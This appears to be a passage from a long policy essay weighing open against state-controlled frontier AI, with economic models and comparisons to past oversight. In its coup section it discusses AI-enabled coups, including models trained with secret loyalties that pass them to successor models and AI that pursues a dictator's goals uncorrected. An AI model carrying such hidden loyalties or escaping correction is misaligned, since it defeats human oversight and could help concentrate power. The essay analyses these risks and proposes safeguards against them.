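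He describes this as a ratchet, in which the government overreaches, retreats after protests and keeps part of what it took. The events of 2026 only partly fit this description. Officials withdrew the licence requirement for Anthropic's models, and their testing framework exempted open models, though they later told companies that this might change.

Leicht's argument differs from older warnings about state power because AI could help the government keep its monopoly, for instance by finding rival projects, whereas a ruler could not use printing presses to find every hidden press.

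Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a more sudden danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. Someone who seizes power has always needed many people to cooperate, and they may refuse. The coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader may no longer need their cooperation.

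The report identifies three risks:

- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him or her.
- **Secret loyalty.** An insider could train a model to serve that insider while it appeared to serve everyone. If the model then helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could control AI that is far better at hacking, strategy or weapons design than anything available to those who might stop them.

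Closure makes exclusive access more likely because fewer people can use the best models. It might make secret loyalties less likely if the government guards its models well, but fewer outsiders would be able to discover them.

These are forecasts, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. A defender of state control can also point out that a company's executives could attempt one, so leaving frontier AI in private hands does not remove the danger. Voters can at least dismiss a president, which they cannot do with a company's executives.

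### How long could a lockdown last?

A coup could succeed with a lead of a few weeks. A lasting lockdown would need much more. The government would have to control or match every foreign developer, prevent leaks, keep up with falling costs and survive changes of leader. If there is the same chance *b* each year that one of these fails, the chance that the lockdown lasts *t* years is:

L(t) = (1 − b)ᵗ

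If a lockdown has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, it has an even chance of lasting about 14 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the annual risk would have to be below 0.07 percent. A government could lower the risk over time by learning from its mistakes, but it would have to lower it a great deal.

Rival states are the most obvious obstacle to closed state control. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind a closed American one. If the American government alone locked down its models, people elsewhere could use Chinese ones. But rivalry between states does not guarantee their citizens' freedom, because the American and Chinese governments could each keep their best AI from the public, much as Orwell expected a few super-states to monopolize the atomic bomb.

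A model leak is harder to reverse than chip smuggling, because one copied file can supply everybody. A leak would weaken the lockdown less if the government controlled the expensive hardware needed to run the model, or if its newer models were already much better.

As training costs fall, small firms could eventually afford to train a model that only a few companies can afford today, so the government would have to watch more and more people. Inspectors who begin with a few giant data centres would end up checking ordinary businesses. Closed state control could survive this if power depended only on the newest AI, but not if an older model were already good enough to help someone make a dangerous virus.

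The last obstacle to a totalitarian regime's survival is the ruler's death. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) observes that Soviet repression eased after Stalin died and Chinese repression eased after Mao died. He concludes that whether a totalitarian regime survives depends on who succeeds its leader. Free countries make the succession harder to control, because a regime must either expose its future leaders to foreign ideas or fall behind. A regime can accept falling behind, as North Korea has. The Kim family has ruled there since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son.

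80,000 Hours suggests that AI could solve the problem of succession by pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator's death. That would require AI that kept pursuing those goals for centuries with no one able to correct it. The charity puts the chance of success at about 5 percent, even if the technology allows it and someone tries.

A permanent lockdown by one country therefore looks unlikely while it has capable rivals. A worldwide agreement to control chips would make AI easier to contain, but it would also remove some of the protection that rivals provide. If one group captured the institution that enforced the agreement, there might be no outside power left to resist.

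### Dividing the control

Leicht thinks the security risks are too real for anyone to stop the government from taking more control, so he wants to divide that control. He wants civilian agencies such as CAISI to stay involved, because once the important information is secret, intelligence agencies can claim that only they know enough to decide. He also wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, and cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress rushed through after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as a warning about waiting for a crisis. A law would also make it harder for officials to govern by private letter, as they did in June 2026.

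He also wants expert evaluators outside the government, protection for whistleblowers, and an accident investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence but does not regulate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the same capabilities. Bullock and colleagues also propose technical tools that let an inspector confirm one fact about a dataset without seeing the rest of it.

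The history of American intelligence gives some idea of which checks on closed state control would work. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the FBI had tried to discredit Martin Luther King and that the NSA had read Americans' international telegrams. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and a special court to approve wiretaps. But the court usually heard only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of almost 34,000 applications, although judges made officials change others.

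Secrecy rules also limited the committees. Some members knew that the NSA was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, but they could not tell the public. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Snowden revealed it. By then, an official privacy board had found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Oversight worked poorly until the program became public, which supports Leicht's emphasis on whistleblowers and outside experts.

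Nuclear oversight has worked best where the regulator was separate from the organisation it regulated. Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then moved safety regulation to a new agency, whose strictness critics blame for the cost of American reactors. The new agency had little authority over the weapons plants. One of them, the Hanford plutonium plant, had deliberately released radioactive iodine over Washington State in 1949, and residents did not learn of it until 1986.

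The armed forces also require at least two people to act together before anyone can handle or launch a nuclear weapon. A similar rule could stop a single engineer from secretly retraining a government's AI, but not a head of government who could order both people to comply. The American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, so a safeguard against AI-enabled coups would need to go further than the nuclear rules do.

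## How do writers weigh openness against closure?

Independent inspectors and divided control make it harder, but not impossible, for a government to abuse a closed technology. Writers on dangerous technologies therefore compare that risk with the harm that open access could do. Most accept that both dangers are real but disagree about how long restrictions can hold, how well people can protect themselves once a capability has spread, and which mistakes a society could recover from.

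### The narrow path

Suleyman wants to avoid both a catastrophe from uncontrolled technology and a surveillance state. He describes a "narrow path" for democracies between chaos and authoritarianism, according to the abstract of Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*. His best argument is that a government need not be confident of success before it tries, because even partial measures gain time.

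*The Coming Wave* ends with ten steps toward containment. Suleyman would fund far more safety research, audit AI models and use chokepoints to slow development. He wants critics to help build the technology and companies to pursue public purposes as well as profit. He wants governments to develop AI themselves, so that they understand it, and to negotiate treaties. He also calls for a more cautious culture among developers and a popular movement for containment. The last step is to make all these measures support one another.

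Reviewers found Suleyman's diagnosis stronger than his remedies. In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs call many of his proposals naive, including an "Apollo program" for AI safety. Landing on the moon was a hard problem with a clear goal, but they think an international safety programme would be more like ending poverty. In a 2023 review for the Diplomatic Courier, Joshua Huminski finds the steps generally sensible but expects domestic politics and rivalry between states to block most of them, so that governments may only be able to contain the damage. Others object that Suleyman relies too heavily on stronger nation-states when the worldwide spread of technology requires more international cooperation.

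That last complaint is partly unfair, since treaties are among the ten steps and only states can enforce them. But the narrow path depends on governments becoming much better at control while their citizens keep them in check. The American government showed much more control than accountability in its June 2026 directive to Anthropic.

### Nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put more trust in restriction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when they published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They expect rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance through AI. Against terrorists and criminals, they propose nonproliferation. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, sets out the usual argument for it in *Nonproliferation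 is the wrong approach to AI misuse*:

1. AI is becoming much better at programming and scientific research.
2. At some point it could make it far easier to attack vital infrastructure or release a new disease.
3. Enough people want to do such things that some of them will try.
4. Nobody can reliably stop them at present, and a single success could kill thousands or millions.
5. Governments must therefore keep the most dangerous models from spreading.

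Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would control AI by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into the models. Such controls can be useful even if they are imperfect. In Sotos's model of survival, halving the number of people able to end civilisation doubles the median time before somebody does.

Toner accepts the first four steps but rejects the conclusion. She distinguishes a *frontier target*, the most advanced models at any given time, from a *fixed-capability target*, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. Chip controls suit frontier targets because the best models keep getting more expensive to train, but a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper to develop. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually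 have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

Long-term nonproliferation therefore depends on dangerous capabilities staying expensive, or on chip controls so thorough that falling costs do not matter. Toner has found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders can prepare, which is close to her own proposal.

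### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the time between clear warning of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. In that time, governments could help electricity and water companies improve their computer security, and software firms could use the newest models to find and fix flaws. To prepare for engineered diseases, governments could require screening of DNA orders, stockpile masks and fund drugs that work against many viruses.

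Restrictions can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread, as can better forecasting, by allowing preparations to start sooner. AI companies already run trials comparing how well people perform steps towards making a biological weapon with and without a model's help. If forecasters could give a year's warning before the first closed model gained a capability, there would be 15 to 22 months to prepare before open-weight models gained it too, given their current lag.

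Software companies faced the tradeoff between openness and closure in October 2026, when frontier models found serious flaws in core internet infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay of its author's personal views, describes the wave of disclosures that followed as an urgent effort to improve security worldwide. It predicts that more such races between defenders and attackers will follow and overlap. In one case, the security company Wiz used AI tools to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of the web. Developers quickly released a fix, but hacking attempts multiplied once the flaws were public. The Netherlands, France, Denmark and Finland temporarily took some official websites offline, according to Fraternité's *Le techno-utopisme de l’IA et les menaces apocalyptiques détournent l’attention*.

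A buffer is useful only if it lasts longer than the preparations take. Toner concedes that it might be too short, especially if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together, or if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes already published models better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is less hopeful that societies could adapt to AI that escapes human control.

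### Resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put even less weight on restricting models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that governments should focus on limiting the damage when something goes wrong. A terrorist with a capable model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a defence at one of those points works whether the terrorist learned from AI, the internet or a textbook.

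Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation makes societies more fragile. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. When only a few companies have the best models, fewer researchers can study their safety. And governments that rely on keeping a model secret will leave everyone unprepared for a leak.

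Some of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help however AI develops. Others, including support for open models and competition between regulators, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They acknowledge this conflict and recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

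Advocates of openness find their best historical evidence in computer security. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) observes that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems. The early internet is a much weaker precedent for openness, since teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Companies recovered from those attacks, but recovery might not be possible after an engineered pandemic.

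The same essay calls a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it targets harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who did not cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June directive against Anthropic did all three. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for such measures, but do not think they are always wrong.

They also admit that resilience is hard for the American government because Congress must provide money and many agencies must cooperate, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few companies. Resilience requires less policing than nonproliferation, but at least as much work from the rest of the state. Even a free remedy can go unused, as happened in Britain with WannaCry.

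Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect highly capable models to remain widely available, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. This is more reassuring about jobs than about attacks, because a company has to retrain staff and rewrite procedures before it benefits from AI, while a criminal may be able to use it the same day, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out. Their position therefore holds only if defenders benefit from AI at least as much as attackers and society can survive any attack that succeeds.

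### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to deliberately speed up inventions that make protection easier than attack, such as better vaccines, air filters and secure software. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he called this approach "d/acc", in which the *d* stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He prefers defences that work without a powerful central authority. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves.

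If this works, a society becomes safer without giving anyone more power over other people, so it no longer has to trade security for liberty. Others make a similar case for defensive AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes models that learn what normal activity looks like in a computer network, a bank or a DNA company, and quickly flag or block anything unusual. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that AI security will resemble fraud prevention more than nonproliferation.

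Defensive acceleration depends on people recognising defensive inventions in advance and then using them. An air filter is easy to classify as defensive because it cannot be used to start an epidemic, but a model that finds software flaws can help attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first. Few people will pay much to prevent a pandemic that may never come, so governments would probably have to fund many defences. Buterin does not rely on defence alone, and suggested in 2025 that governments should be able, as a last resort, to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

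### Do open societies correct their mistakes faster?

An older argument for openness starts from the fact that rulers make mistakes. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper asked how to organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule. He favoured small reforms because people can see whether they work and reverse them if they do not.

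The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to risk in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that a government that forbids everything not yet proved safe prevents some accidents but also blocks inventions that would have saved lives. He thought prevention made sense for dangers people understand well, and resilience was better for those they don't. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that nobody can foresee every danger, so a civilisation's safety depends on how quickly it can create new knowledge. A society that slows research may lack the knowledge it needs when an unexpected disaster comes.

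The Dugway and Sverdlovsk accidents support part of this argument. Both technologies were closed, but only the American public learned the truth quickly. Popper's argument is therefore a clearer case for restrictions that citizens can examine and repeal than for having no restrictions.

Learning from mistakes also requires people to notice and survive them. Companies have sold CFCs, insecure software and unsafe cars, and then corrected the problem, sometimes after many deaths. If a published model helped someone release a virus that killed a billion people, the survivors would learn a great deal, but that would not help the people who died.

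### An economic model of slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines when it is worth waiting to adopt a new technology. In its model, a planner who wants the best result for society decides when each sector of the economy should switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology produces more and improves faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

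The planner should let a sector adopt the new technology only if:

αN − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N / (ρ − g_N)]

O and N measure the quality of the old and new technologies, which improve at the yearly rates g_O and g_N. The sector produces O with the old technology and αN with the new one, so the left side is the yearly gain from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly chance that the disaster then occurs, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, made up of the old technology's lost output and the amount by which the harm, δN, exceeds the new technology's output. The planner discounts the future at rate ρ, and dividing by ρ minus a growth rate adds up all future years.

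Suppose the old technology produces 1 unit a year and improves by 1 percent a year, while the new one produces 1.2 and improves by 2 percent. A disaster would do twice as much harm as the new technology's output. The planner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster would take ten years to appear on average, and the sector would have an even chance of being stuck. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the gain from switching is 0.2, and the expected cost is:

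0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × (25 + 40) = 0.325

The planner should therefore wait. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, and after about three and a half years the gain from adopting the technology exceeds the expected harm. Sectors where the technology could do less harm should adopt it sooner, so adoption starts slowly and spreads.

A technology that improves faster can justify a longer wait. If the new technology improved by 4 percent a year instead of 2, the planner should wait about six and a half years. Faster improvement increases the harm a disaster would do. It also means that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses comparatively little.

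If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero and the planner should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive. The result also depends on the planner learning about the danger simply by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harms only through use. In its model, wide adoption in one period reveals whether the technology is harmful, so people can abandon it in the next.

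Suppose the technology's benefit is 1 per period, its possible harm is 4, and a benefit next period is worth 90 percent of one now. A planner who ignored the future would adopt it only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent, but one who counts the value of learning and can reverse the decision should accept a chance of up to about 39 percent. This formalizes the error-correction argument. Gans finds that there is again a case for caution if adoption is irreversible.

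Each assumption fits some dangers better than others. Companies may discover that an AI model gives bad financial advice only by using it, and they can then stop. A laboratory can test whether an unreleased model helps novices make a virus, and nobody should wait for an epidemic to find out.

Neither model is directly about openness, since a government could slow the use of AI in hospitals and schools while anyone could still download the weights. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out foreign rivals because their planner controls the whole economy. They show that companies adopt new technology too quickly when other people bear part of the harm, and they recommend taxes for each sector, or temporary bans where the possible harm is greatest. Their model therefore supports delaying some uses of AI, but it does not support giving the state sole control of it.

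### A rule for choosing

A simple rule brings the dangers of openness and closure together. Closure is worthwhile if:

(yearly fall in catastrophe risk × loss from a catastrophe) > benefits forgone each year + (yearly risk of state abuse × loss from abuse)

The risk of abuse here is the extra risk that closure creates. Suppose that closure cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, that a catastrophe and a tyranny would each do 100 units of harm, and that closure gives up benefits worth 0.4 units a year. The left side is then 0.8. If the yearly risk of abuse is 0.2 percent, the right side is 0.6, so closure is better. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the right side is 0.9, so openness is better. The two sides are equal when the risk of abuse is 0.4 percent.

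Changing one assumption at a time shows how easily the answer can flip.

| Assumptions | Gain from closure | Cost of closure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse risk of 0.2 percent | 0.8 | 0.6 | Closure |
| Abuse risk of 0.5 percent | 0.8 | 0.9 | Openness |
| Abuse risk of 0.2 percent, but leaky controls cut catastrophe risk only to 0.6 percent | 0.4 | 0.6 | Openness |
| Abuse risk of 0.2 percent, but a lasting tyranny costs 300 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Openness |
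| Abuse risk of 0.2 percent, but catastrophe risk falls only from 0.1 to 0.02 percent | 0.08 | 0.6 | Openness |
| Abuse risk of 0.5 percent, but a catastrophe costs 1,000 | 8 | 0.9 | Closure |

A government that lacks the capacity to enforce its controls gives up the benefits of openness without gaining much protection, and one that its citizens cannot restrain is more likely to abuse its power.

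Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations of this kind. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past ones, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. In the table, a tenfold difference in catastrophe risk reverses the answer. People also disagree about how bad extinction would be, and about how bad it is to restrict someone's freedom on the basis of a disputed belief. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good, or at least no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them prove wrong.

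This is a good reason not to set policy by the rule alone. But a government that refuses to estimate the risks still has to decide whether to allow a model's publication, and its decision implies a view of those risks. The rule helps people find which estimate they disagree about.

The rule also treats each year separately, although some decisions are hard to reverse. A government can license a model this year and permit its publication next year, but it cannot recall published weights, which favours temporary closure. But governments may be reluctant to give up new powers, as Leicht warns, so the case is strongest for restrictions that expire unless the legislature renews them.

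### Arrangements between the extremes

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell expect that restricting access to some capabilities will become increasingly necessary as AI improves. Structured access, which keeps the weights on the developer's computers, restricts access while preserving most of the benefits. A company willing to adopt it needs little help from the state beyond protection against foreign spies. But to cover every dangerous model, the state must also require structured access of unwilling companies and be able to test whether their safeguards work.

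Jailbreaks or theft can defeat these controls, as the newsletter *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes. Structured access also stops containing a capability once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

Trusted-partner release is narrower, because the developer gives a model only to selected organisations, so that defenders can use it before attackers can. Somebody has to choose the partners, check who they are and remove those who misuse the model. If the state does this, it needs technical experts, published criteria and a way for rejected applicants to appeal. Otherwise officials can favour their friends or their own interests. In April 2026 the White House in effect vetoed Anthropic's plan to expand corporate access to its Mythos model from about 50 companies to about 120, partly because it feared that the government would not get enough use of the model, according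 to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #166*.

Lawfare warned in 2026 that passing an arbitrary review may depend as much on good relations with the government as on safety, and that pre-release reviews miss the risks from models that companies use only internally. Trusted-partner release helps only the organisations on the list, while schools, small hospitals and local governments may have the weakest defences. It loses its purpose when attackers get a comparable model, or when so many partners have access that one of them leaks the restricted model.

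With delayed publication, the developer plans to release everything, but not immediately. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It then published larger versions in stages. In August two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, which they said took about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm and gave researchers time to study the model, but it could not have worked much longer because others could build their own copies.

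A delay needs a deadline and a plan for using the time. For a software flaw, the state can warn the organisations at risk and make sure they install the fix. Publishing the fix often reveals the flaw to attackers, as in the PHP case, so organisations that are slow to install it may be in more danger than before. The delay fails if another researcher makes the same discovery before it ends. It also achieves little if nobody has found a defence, because attackers will be just as dangerous when it ends.

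### What evidence would change these positions?

Most of these positions rest on claims that events could prove wrong.

| Position | What it depends on | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow path (Suleyman) | Governments can gain control of technology and remain accountable | Repeated abuse of new powers, or democracies that still cannot enforce modest rules |
| Nonproliferation (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Controls can keep dangerous capabilities rare for a long time | Open-weight models that keep reaching dangerous abilities within months, despite strict chip controls |
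| Adaptation buffers (Toner) | Defenders get enough warning and use it | Dangerous abilities that arrive without warning, or known weaknesses still unrepaired when they spread |
| Resilience (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Defenders benefit from AI as much as attackers do, and society can absorb the attacks that succeed | A sustained rise in damage from AI-assisted attacks despite heavy spending on defence, or proof that AI can guide a novice through making an epidemic virus |
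| Defensive acceleration (Buterin) | People can identify defensive inventions and put them into use widely | Supposedly defensive tools that mostly help attackers, or good defences that few people adopt |
| Error correction (Popper, Wildavsky and Deutsch) | People can see their mistakes and survive them | A credible route from one mistake to a disaster that nobody could reverse |
| Slower adoption (Acemoglu and Lensman) | Harm is hard to reverse, and people can learn about it without wide use | Harms that appear only after wide use and are easy to undo |
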